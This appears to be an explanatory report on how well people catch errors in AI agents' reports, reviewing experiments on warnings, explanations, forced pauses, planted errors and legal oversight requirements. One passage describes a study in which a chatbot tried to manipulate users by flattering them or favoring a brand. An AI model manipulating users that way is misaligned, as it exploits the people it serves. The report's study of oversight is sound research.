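The evidence of AI use in the US case is indirect. In May 2025, a commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, found that seven of the studies it cited did not appear to exist. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government replaced the references. The Washington Post then found that some web addresses in the original report contained a marker associated with OpenAI's tools. This is strong evidence that someone used a chatbot to find sources, but it doesn't show who wrote the false references or whether AI also drafted the text. The commission later published a policy strategy that built on the report, though again nobody has traced a particular policy to an invented study.

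In all three cases, people outside the organizations found the errors after publication. The reports had presumably passed some internal review, and the two clients had accepted Deloitte's work. The outsiders found the errors without special access, by knowing the field or looking up a reference. Software can partly take over the lookups.

Deloitte's recommendations stayed the same in both countries even though some of the references supporting them were false. The analysis may never have depended on those references, in which case they misled readers about how Deloitte had reached its conclusions. Or the conclusions may have needed that support, and nobody worked through the argument again without it. Similarly, in the case of the Birmingham ban, removing the West Ham match from the police report would have made the report more accurate but would not have made its case about Amsterdam any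 sounder.

### Why public cases give no error rate

Errors become public cases only when someone catches them. The false match came to light after someone leaked the police report, The Sunday Times questioned its accuracy, and a parliamentary committee asked about it. A risk assessment for an ordinary match would not have attracted that attention. Most budgets and internal research reports never have an outside reader.

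The public cases also overrepresent errors that are easy to prove. A reader can quickly check whether a football match took place or a book exists, but an outsider can't look up whether an agent counted a team twice or left out a competitor's lower price. Invented references may therefore be a small part of the problem, even though they make up most of the known cases.

No one knows how many AI-assisted reports organizations have used, or what share of the errors in them people have found. Ten public cases could be half of 20 serious errors or a thousandth of 10,000. These cases show that a false claim can get through several layers of review in a police force, a consulting firm or a government. But an organization that wants to know how often its own reviewers miss errors has to measure that.

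## Whether warnings, explanations and forced pauses help

An organization that finds its reviewers are missing too many errors could print a warning on each report, have the agent explain its figures and link to its sources, or make reviewers answer a question before they approve the report. Researchers have tested all of these measures, mostly on short questions rather than long reports, and the results conflict.

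### More caution or better judgment

A measure can lower the over-reliance rate just by making people reject more analyses, including correct ones. Suppose a department's agent writes 100 budget reports, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. The department first puts a warning on every report, then replaces the warnings with links from each salary total to the payroll records.

| | Right reports accepted | Wrong reports accepted | Over-reliance rate |
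| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No measure | 72 of 80 (90%) | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Warning | 54 of 80 (67.5%) | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Links to payroll | 72 of 80 (90%) | 12 of 20 | 60% |

In this invented example, both measures cut the over-reliance rate by 20 points, but only the links helped the manager tell bad reports from good ones. The warning made her reject a quarter of the reports she would otherwise have accepted, regardless of their quality. She would have done as well by rejecting a quarter of them at random.

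A measure improves judgment only if it leads people to accept fewer wrong outputs without leading them to reject equally many more right ones. Many measures don't do this. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted seven in which the measures had a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect.

A measure that fails this test may still be worth having if errors are expensive enough. The warning made the manager redo 18 more good reports and four more bad ones. If redoing a report costs $500 and a bad one costs $50,000, she spent $11,000 to avoid losing $200,000, assuming she redid the bad ones correctly. But the department could have gotten the same benefit by redoing a random quarter of the reports she approved.

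### Disclaimers and other warnings

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports an experiment with 400 people that compared several ways of presenting a language model's advice. Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, and estimated how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in two photographed jars. They answered each question without help, saw advice from GPT-4o that was good or bad at random, and then answered again.

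One group saw plain advice, and a second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw the advice with the words the model was least certain of highlighted. A fourth saw the model's reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the answer from it. The table covers the LSAT questions on which the advice differed from a participant's own answer.

| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Ratio |
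| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The ratio is the share of right advice that people followed divided by the share of wrong advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means they followed right and wrong advice at the same rate, so they couldn't tell the two apart. Highlighting, and leaving out the answer, reduced over-reliance the most, but people also followed less of the right advice. Only the disclaimer raised the ratio by a statistically significant amount.

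The evidence that a one-sentence disclaimer has this effect is thin. It comes from two questions, and the researchers made enough comparisons that one of them could easily have looked significant by chance. The disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio for the jars. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that never changes.

In the jar task, leaving out the final answer had much the same effect as the warning in the invented example. If any move toward the advice counts as following it, people followed unhelpful advice 57% of the time instead of 85%, and helpful advice 67% instead of 91%. They may have decided finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

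Highlighting can also miss errors in an agent's report, because it marks words to which the model gave a low probability, and those aren't necessarily the facts most likely to be false. If the agent's spreadsheet contains the double-counted salary total, the model will probably copy the number into its report with high confidence, and the highlighting won't mark it.

Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often with the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" as without it. In another experiment, measures that focused on sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments with a more favorable result. People classified tissue samples in a simulated diagnosis task, and warning them about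 the AI's errors made them less likely to pick up its bias.

Telling people where an AI tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which such descriptions helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. A manager who reads "this agent sometimes counts transferred staff twice" knows what to look up in the payroll records, which they wouldn't learn from "this report may contain errors". But someone has to discover the agent's weaknesses first, and they may change with the next version.

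The timing of a warning may matter too. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favoring a brand. Some participants saw a warning when a separate program detected manipulation in the conversation. They followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% for people who had no warnings. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand made no significant difference.

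These figures cover only recommendations that people should have resisted, so the warnings may also have put them off good ones. It also isn't clear how the warnings worked. Participants could flag messages they thought were manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and those who saw warnings didn't flag significantly more.

### Explanations

An explanation can show a reviewer where an AI went wrong, but it can also make a wrong answer seem justified. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task from scratch.

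They tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its suggestion. Others also saw its route drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. They also found the right exit more often overall, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. But when the researchers wrote the route out in words ("left, up, right"), over-reliance was about as high as with no explanation, perhaps because following a long list of directions through a maze takes as much work as solving it.

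The researchers then made the mistakes more obvious by coloring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, with about 45 wrong suggestions between them, so the true acceptance rate may be above zero. Still, the result suggests that people will reject a wrong answer when they can see at a glance that it is wrong.

The drawn route is more like a link from a salary total to the payroll records than like an agent's written account of its reasoning. The researchers made sure that the route always exposed the AI's mistake, but a language model's explanation may not. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 people check factual claims with either a model's explanations or a search engine. People who used the explanations were faster and about as accurate, but they relied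 on the model too much when its explanation was wrong.

### Source links and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on explanations and source links. The researchers gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from an AI that was right half the time. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

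| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Source links | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Without explanations or links, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Links helped, raising acceptance of right answers by six points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by ten.

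People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw links alone, but they didn't necessarily make the best decisions. If the rates in the table held for AIs of any accuracy, links alone would produce more correct final answers than links with explanations only when the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate AI, adding explanations would help because more of the AI's answers would be right, and people reject fewer right answers when they also see an explanation. An organization would be unlikely to use an agent that was right only 57% of the time, so it might do better to provide both, unless accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

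Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 37% of the time if they opened a link, 24% if they saw links but didn't open them, and about 20% if there were no links. Those who opened links may have been more careful anyway, and even they were wrong in nearly two-thirds of these cases.

The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the sources agents cite. Opening sources won't help much if they contain the same mistake, as search results often did in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

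People could have caught some errors by rereading the explanation or doing a short calculation. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes it about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations, though the contradictions occurred in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. People would probably notice even fewer contradictions in a budget where the conflicting figures are many pages apart.

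### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice, for example by making them wait for it or commit to their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that such designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did when people made decisions about nutrition. But as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, the designs also made people follow less of the correct advice, so over-reliance fell partly because people were more reluctant to accept any advice. People also tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

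Having people answer before they see the AI's advice isn't enough by itself. Everyone in the LSAT experiment answered first, and those who saw plain advice still switched to 56% of the wrong answers that contradicted their own. Forcing people to do more doesn't always help either. In the experiment on manipulative chatbots, some participants had to write a response to each warning before they could continue. They followed 63% of the manipulative recommendations, which wasn't significantly different from the rate with a plain warning or no warning.

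Forcing also failed in a task with much higher stakes, judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent. In a 373-participant study cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of three forcing designs reduced the bias that came from the AI's recommendations. This was particularly true of participants who didn't enjoy effortful thinking.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on something closer to an agent's report. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews and restructuring the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, they saw the AI's plan and a draft based on it. In three of the tasks, the draft was over 500 words long. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft.

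The researchers assigned each person to one of four conditions. The control group only clicked "Proceed" before giving feedback on the work. A second group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A third had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed, and a fourth did both exercises.

People who looked for assumptions had the lowest rate of over-reliance, and those who imagined a step failing had the highest. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The result is therefore better evidence that the choice of question matters than that asking a question helps at all. The group that looked for assumptions also rejected the fewest correct drafts, so there is no sign that it had just become more suspicious, though the difference in rejections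 could be due to chance.

The result is harder to interpret because of a further analysis in the paper, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks. In that analysis, looking for assumptions was associated with *less* accurate feedback than the control condition. But the adjusted analysis also reverses the ranking of the tasks, with feedback apparently more accurate on flawed drafts than on sound ones. This may be because someone swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback, in which case the adjusted analysis would favor looking for assumptions. Until someone clears this up or repeats the experiment, it's hard to put much weight on either analysis.

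Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the questions could help. Both exercises often led participants to go back to the source material, including some who had barely looked at it. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, the participant noticed that the plan relied on information the AI had never received. A manager who asked what the agent had assumed about its list of staff might discover that the list included one team twice.

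However, the drafts in this study always followed the plans, so anyone who found the flaw in the plan had also found the flaw in the draft. Questions about the plan would be less useful if the agent didn't follow it.

### Letting the AI decline to answer

An AI can also abstain, meaning that it gives no advice on some cases, ideally those where it would probably be wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how abstention affects people's use of the advice they do get. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised them on either all or only some of the decisions. The researchers told the second group that the AI advised selectively, but they chose at random which decisions it skipped, so its advice was no better than the first group's.

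People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes gave none, while other participants tended to accept less. The researchers attribute this to the effort of reconciling advice with one's own judgment. When the first group got advice every time, they accepted less of it as the experiment went on, even though the advice was always appropriate. This decline was smaller when the AI sometimes gave no advice.

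The advice was never wrong, so the experiment is about under-reliance. It suggests that an agent's occasional silence could make experts more receptive to good advice, but it can't show whether they would also accept more bad advice. An expert who believes an agent speaks only when it is sure may have less reason to check what it tells her.

Abstention can still prevent errors by keeping wrong outputs from reaching anyone. Suppose an agent would get 10 of 100 estimates wrong, but it declines to produce 20 of them, including 7 of the 10 it would get wrong. Of the remaining 80, 3 are wrong, or 3.75%. But the reviewer in the earlier cost example stops checking once the error rate falls below about 4.2%, so all 3 errors get through. Without abstention, she would have caught 6 of the 10 errors and missed 4. Abstention therefore lets through only one fewer error, and someone still has to produce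 the other 20 estimates.

### Why the results conflict

The findings probably disagree partly because some answers were easier to check than others. A drawn route helped in a large maze because it is much easier to spot a line through a wall than to find the way out. It didn't help in a small maze, which people could easily solve without it. No one can look up whether a patient will become violent, so making people think longer about the AI's prediction may not have given them any new information to judge it by. In a budget, a pause could help a manager check the salary total against payroll, but it would help less with a forecast of supplier prices two years from now.

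People also differ in how much they enjoy thinking hard, which psychologists call need for cognition. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people with less of it are more likely to over-rely on AI. Forcing may help those people least, perhaps because they just wait for a forced pause to end. In *To Trust or to Think*, it mainly benefited participants with a high need for cognition. Easier checking may have the opposite pattern. In the medium mazes of the maze experiments, the drawn route seemed to help people more the less they liked effortful thinking, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis and found no such pattern in the largest mazes.

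The length of the analysis also matters. The experiments on disclaimers, explanations and source links used mazes, jars or single questions with one answer each. Someone given a one-line answer with three links knows what to check, but a twenty-page budget might have 60 links, and the manager has to decide which to open. Of the experiments discussed here, only the one by Ghosh and colleagues used long documents, and it found no significant reduction in over-reliance compared with a simple "Proceed" button. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned display of an agent's actions, which also didn't change how many wrong answers people caught.

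People find many of these measures annoying, and their opinions are a poor guide to what works. Participants in the LSAT experiment rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice, and the highlighting didn't significantly improve their judgment. In the study of writing tasks, people rated the combination of both exercises most helpful, though it didn't significantly reduce over-reliance. One person complained that imagining a step failing "interrupted my thought process."

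Annoyance could matter more in an office than in these experiments, because office workers have time to find ways around a measure. The LSAT experiment took most people about ten minutes, and the study of writing tasks took about an hour. Participants who looked for assumptions usually examined more steps of the plan than they had to, but they reviewed only five drafts. A manager who must name an assumption on every budget for a year could learn to click the first plausible option without reading the plan.

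## Whether accountability, training and planted errors help

An organization can also change the reviewers' job instead of the software. It can hold reviewers responsible for missed errors, train them, test them with planted errors, or pay them for catching errors. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from simulators, airports and hospitals, and little of it involves AI agents' reports.

### Holding reviewers accountable

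In the earlier cost example, the reviewer stopped checking because an error that cost the organization $50,000 cost her only $2,000. Accountability could narrow that gap, because if she expects to explain her approvals, she has more to lose by signing work she hasn't read.

In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces errors among people using an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants made fewer errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. It probably matters a lot what people are accountable for, since a manager who is accountable for delivering budgets on time has a reason to check less.

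In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect, perhaps because pilots already answer for their flights at work. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. But the researchers made that comparison after the fact, and careful people may both feel accountable and check more.

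*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable. This is encouraging, but it may not apply to offices, which are unlikely to keep an agent that is wrong 40% of the time.

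None of these experiments used long reports. Accountability in an office also depends on someone finding the error later, and a harsh penalty gives a reviewer who discovers her mistake after signing a reason to keep quiet.

### Training people on failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared warning people that an automated aid can fail with letting them experience its failures. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check all of its output against the life-support system's readings.

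All the students heard that the aid might fail. For half of them, it also stayed silent during two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected faults. In the test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, then missed two and misdiagnosed another.

| | Warned only | Warned and experienced missed alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
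| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who had practiced with missed alarms did much better on the first missed alarm that followed. By the second, the other group had caught up, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. But the practice made students no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. About a fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong, so they needed help interpreting the evidence more than a reminder to look at it.

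An earlier experiment from the same laboratory found the reverse pattern. Practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. Similarly, the study of two-person crews by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong directives but no more likely to notice events that the aid had missed.

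These studies were small (Bahner and colleagues analyzed 23 people), but in all of them people learned mainly about the kind of failure they had practiced on. A manager who has practiced on reports with invented references may get good at checking references but still miss a contract that the agent left out. Her training would need examples of each kind of failure, including omissions and figures that the agent guessed after a file failed to open.

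General courses on AI seem to offer less protection. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians still did worse with flawed advice after a 20-hour course, though the course may have helped somewhat. Explaining how models go wrong may work more like the warning in the spacecraft experiment than like experiencing a failure.

A newer trial shows that such training leaves room for improvement. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a 95% interval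 from 1.4 to 13.9. Three other language models produced the ratings, so the gain depended on software as well as on the physicians. The trial tested both cues together, so the benchmark figure alone might have had little effect.

Showing people failures can also discourage them from using an AI that is worth using. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people work on diagrams with an AI that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used it less when they saw more errors, and errors on easy tasks did not deter them significantly more than errors on hard ones. If half the reports in a training session are bad, staff may then distrust an agent that is wrong once in fifty reports.

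The best evidence on training people to deal with agents' work still comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, who found that programmers improved after getting feedback. Practice may partly explain the improvement. The programmers did only three more tasks after the feedback, so nobody knows whether the improvement would last a month.

### Using planted errors to measure review

An organization could measure its own over-reliance rate by planting known errors in some reports and counting how many the reviewers catch.

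Airports have used planted threats in baggage screening for years. Software called threat image projection adds images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray scans of between 1% and 4% of bags. A security officer who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the object was planted. If it was, the system removes the image and the officer inspects the bag again.

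Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested how well planted images measure officers' performance. They analyzed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers at a European airport saw over four years. For most of that time, about 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in officers' scores reflected real differences between them rather than noise. That is enough for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, such as who needs retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images per officer in each half-year.

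Officers' scores on planted images also predicted how well they found real prohibited objects in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle the objects past them. An officer whose score was one standard deviation better had almost 50% higher odds of finding the object. Officers caught 79% of the real objects, a smaller share than of the planted images. The scores were therefore useful for ranking officers but too high as estimates of how often they catch real objects.

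An office would have far fewer tests. Suppose a department plants 20 errors in its agent's budget reports over several months, and the reviewers catch 12. Their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%, so they might be missing anywhere from a fifth to nearly two-thirds of such errors.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
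| 20 | 12 | 60% | 36–81% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 50–70% |
| 500 | 300 | 60% | 56–64% |

If the department then trains its reviewers and they catch 15 of the next 20, the improvement could easily be luck. An airport officer in the study saw an average of 345 planted images every six months. If 3% of reports contain a planted error, a reviewer who handles ten reports a week would see about 15 planted errors a year and need almost seven years to see 100. Ten reviewers together would see 100 in eight months, so the department could learn how well its review works overall long before it could fairly judge any one reviewer.

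Planting five errors in each test report would give only a little more information than planting one. A reviewer who skims a report will probably miss all five, so the results mostly reflect how attentive she was that day.

The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose the reviewers who caught 12 of the 20 planted errors also found 12 real ones. If the real errors were equally hard to find, there were about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 of them, and about eight got through. Replacing 60% with the ends of the interval gives a range of 3 to 21 missed errors. If the planted errors were easier to find than the real ones, as at the airport, more real errors probably got through than estimated.

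In experiments, researchers have planted errors in agents' work. Dissanayake and colleagues planted them in code, and Anthropic planted dangerous commands. These short studies with recruited participants show that planted errors can measure how well people review agents' work, but they don't show what happens when a department keeps planting errors for years.

### Making errors less rare

Planted errors might also improve detection, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. If 2% of an agent's reports have a real error and the department plants one in another 3%, reviewers will encounter errors two and a half times as often.

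That may still be too rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when 10% or fewer of the images contain one. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared two ways of using the same amount of readers' time, with volunteers searching for letters or blurry disks that stood in for tumors. In one, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add images that always had a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The volunteers got feedback only on the added images.

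With the added targets, people found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms. They had become readier to report a target without clearly getting better at recognizing one. Chen and Howe had hoped to follow the experiments with a clinical trial, but concluded that the results didn't justify it. (An organization might still want that trade if a missed error costs far more than a false alarm.)

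Concentrating the planted targets may work better. In an experiment that Chen and Howe describe, Wolfe and colleagues gave people 1,000 simulated luggage X-rays, 2% of which had a target, and inserted ten bursts of 40 images in which half the images had one. People got feedback only during the bursts. They then missed targets no more often in the ordinary images than in the bursts, though false alarms rose again. Two later studies, with baggage screeners and with specialists who check cell samples for cervical cancer, found that bursts also helped people tell targets from harmless objects. But the effect fades within a few dozen images.

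The office equivalent would be a short practice session on flawed reports, with the answers provided, before the day's real reviews. Nobody seems to have tested this with agents' reports. The planted errors would have to resemble the errors that matter, since putting water bottles in 44% of the luggage images did not help people find the guns that appeared in 1%. Practice on arithmetic mistakes might likewise do little to help reviewers notice a missing contract.

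### What planting errors costs

A planting program is a form of staff surveillance. EU rules require extra training for airport officers whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize officers for their scores. The scores were often too imprecise for these uses. In the last half-year of the airport study, an officer had to see 324 images for their score to reach a reliability of 0.8, and 82% of officers had seen fewer. An office with 15 tests per reviewer has too little data to justify disciplining anyone. It could tell staff that the program exists and report results only for the whole department.

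People may also learn to recognize planted errors. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examined how realistic planted images look, and Buser and colleagues report that officers at one airport judged about a third of them unrealistic. Scores in the four-year study rose over time, perhaps because officers were improving or because they had seen the same fake knives before. In a budget, a planted figure might stand out because someone rounded it differently. Reviewers could then achieve a high catch rate by looking for planted errors while neglecting the agent's own mistakes.

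Finding a planted error, or learning that there isn't one, can also make people relax too soon. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted image. They therefore recommend continuing covert tests with real objects. A reviewer who finds the planted error in a report might similarly stop reading.

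The most serious risk would be that a planted error affects a real decision. At the airport, the fake knife exists only on the screen and disappears after the officer responds. A false salary total is harder to undo. If the reviewer misses it and changes the hiring plan to fit, restoring the original total doesn't correct the plan. The department would need to hold each test report until it had removed the error and anything based on it. Testing people on copies of old reports is safer, provided they can't recognize the reports.

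### Paying reviewers to catch planted errors

Paying reviewers bonuses for accurate reports becomes very expensive as an agent improves, even if the employer checks only a random sample, because a reviewer who approves every report from an agent that is 98% accurate still collects 98% of the bonuses.

Yin and colleagues propose that employers deliberately plant errors in the AI's output on a small share of tasks and pay reviewers a bonus for correcting them. A reviewer who approves everything never earns this bonus. How much a reviewer can expect to earn depends on how often the employer plants errors, which stays the same when the AI gets better.

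In the earlier cost example, checking a report cost the reviewer $50 of effort and caught 60% of errors. Suppose the department plants an error in 5% of reports and pays a bonus b for each one she corrects. Leaving aside her other reasons to check, checking is worth her effort when

0.05 × 0.6 × b > $50

so the bonus has to be more than about $1,667. She would earn it on 3% of reports, and the department would pay an average of $50 per report. Paying her for error-free reports would have cost about $4,130 per report when the agent was wrong 2% of the time.

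The department still has to decide whether the checks are worth having. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, each check is worth $600 and the scheme is well worth its cost. If the rate is 0.1%, a check is worth only $30, but the bonus would still lead the reviewer to spend $50 of effort on it.

Yin and colleagues also suggest varying the bonus with the difficulty of the task. They describe two ways to create planted errors. An employer can alter the AI's output, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce unnatural mistakes. It can also reuse mistakes that the AI made and people later corrected. These look natural, but there may not be enough of them.

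The scheme is still theoretical for agents' reports. The proof assumes a rational, well-informed reviewer who decides how much effort to make before she can tell which tasks are tests. If she can easily recognize a planted error, she can collect the bonus and skip the rest of the report. The employer also has to know the right answer to every test in advance, which is practical for a salary total but not for next year's supplier prices. Rewards also have limited effect, as Hadjipanayi and colleagues found with rare targets.

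### Breaks, rotation and unaided practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organizations train people to recognize fatigue, rotate reviewers to protect their attention, and preserve their skills in the subject. These proposals are sensible, but they come from a position paper, and the evidence supporting them comes from other kinds of work.

Airport officers usually inspect X-rays for about 20 minutes before rotating to another position. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss center for security research, describes a study in which officers' detection of planted images began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. It dropped by only 2% at first, then fell faster. According to the newsletter, breaks generally improve performance on tasks that need sustained attention.

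This evidence is most relevant to someone who answers an agent's permission requests all afternoon. A manager reviewing a twenty-page budget can stop whenever she likes, and a forced change every 20 minutes might make her lose track of how the figures fit together. Rotating reviewers between reports would avoid that problem. It could also bring in someone who notices different things, but a newcomer may know less about the department and so be worse at spotting a missing contract.

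Unaided practice means that reviewers regularly do some of the analysis without the agent. Wharton attributes the suggestion to Prasanna Tambe, a researcher there. The case for it is based on evidence that people lose or never acquire skills when an AI does the work, such as the fall in detection among the Polish endoscopists. But that evidence doesn't show how much practice would preserve a skill. No study discussed here tested whether preparing some budgets without the agent, such as one in ten, makes an analyst better at catching errors in the rest.

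Practice of this kind also provides a check on the agent's work, which may justify some of the expense. If an analyst prepares a budget before seeing the agent's version, the department can compare two independent totals. Someone investigating a large difference would find the double-counted team, even if the practice hadn't improved the analyst's skills.

### Requiring a human signature

Many organizations and governments respond to these problems by requiring a person to oversee the AI. The best-known legal rule, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the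 necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 covers high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, but not most office work. An agent that drafts a department's budget, for example, would normally fall outside the rule. Even for high-risk uses, the article doesn't require a signature on every output. The act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

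Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't do what the policies ask, because they don't reliably recognize when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that requiring oversight makes flawed systems seem acceptable. A government can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

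The experiments on wrong advice support much of the first objection, although "can't" is too strong for people who catch a substantial share of the errors. The second objection can hold even if reviewers catch some errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of them, but her signature persuades three later readers not to check. The organization may then let more errors through than if the report had been marked "unreviewed".

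Mitchell and colleagues argue, roughly, that people can design review better and test whether it works. They criticize governance rules for listing what overseers must do while hardly considering whether overseers can realistically do it, and they want developers and employers to give overseers the support they need. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that most research on oversight consists of artificial checking tasks or conceptual arguments, which leaves a gap in the evidence for any such design.

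Green's own proposal is compatible with this reply. He would make a government agency justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. The disagreement is then mostly about what happens when nobody has that evidence. Green would make the organization wait for it, whereas an ordinary sign-off rule lets the organization use the system as long as someone signs.

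Planted errors could provide some of that evidence, but a small test would leave a lot of uncertainty. If a department required its reviewers to catch at least half of all serious errors and they caught 12 of 20 planted ones, their true catch rate could still be above or below half.

Another option is to stop requiring people to approve outputs they barely read. In the discussion that Wharton published, Alex Moehring, an economist at Purdue University, suggested letting the AI decide cases in which it is highly confident and having people focus on harder ones. Reviewers would no longer have to approve hundreds of routine outputs, but any error the AI made with high confidence would get through.

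## Whether software can do the checking

Much of the effort of reviewing an agent's report goes into finding the evidence. A manager who doubts a salary total has to work out which ledger entries the agent used and what it did with them before she can check the total. Software can do part of this work if the agent keeps a record linking each claim to its source, data and code.

### Following one figure back to its source

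Suppose a budget puts next year's salaries at $2,150,000. The record behind that figure includes the version of the ledger the agent opened, the entries it selected, the code that added them up and the result. A checking program can confirm that the ledger exists and contains those entries, run the code on them again, and compare the new result with the figure in the budget.

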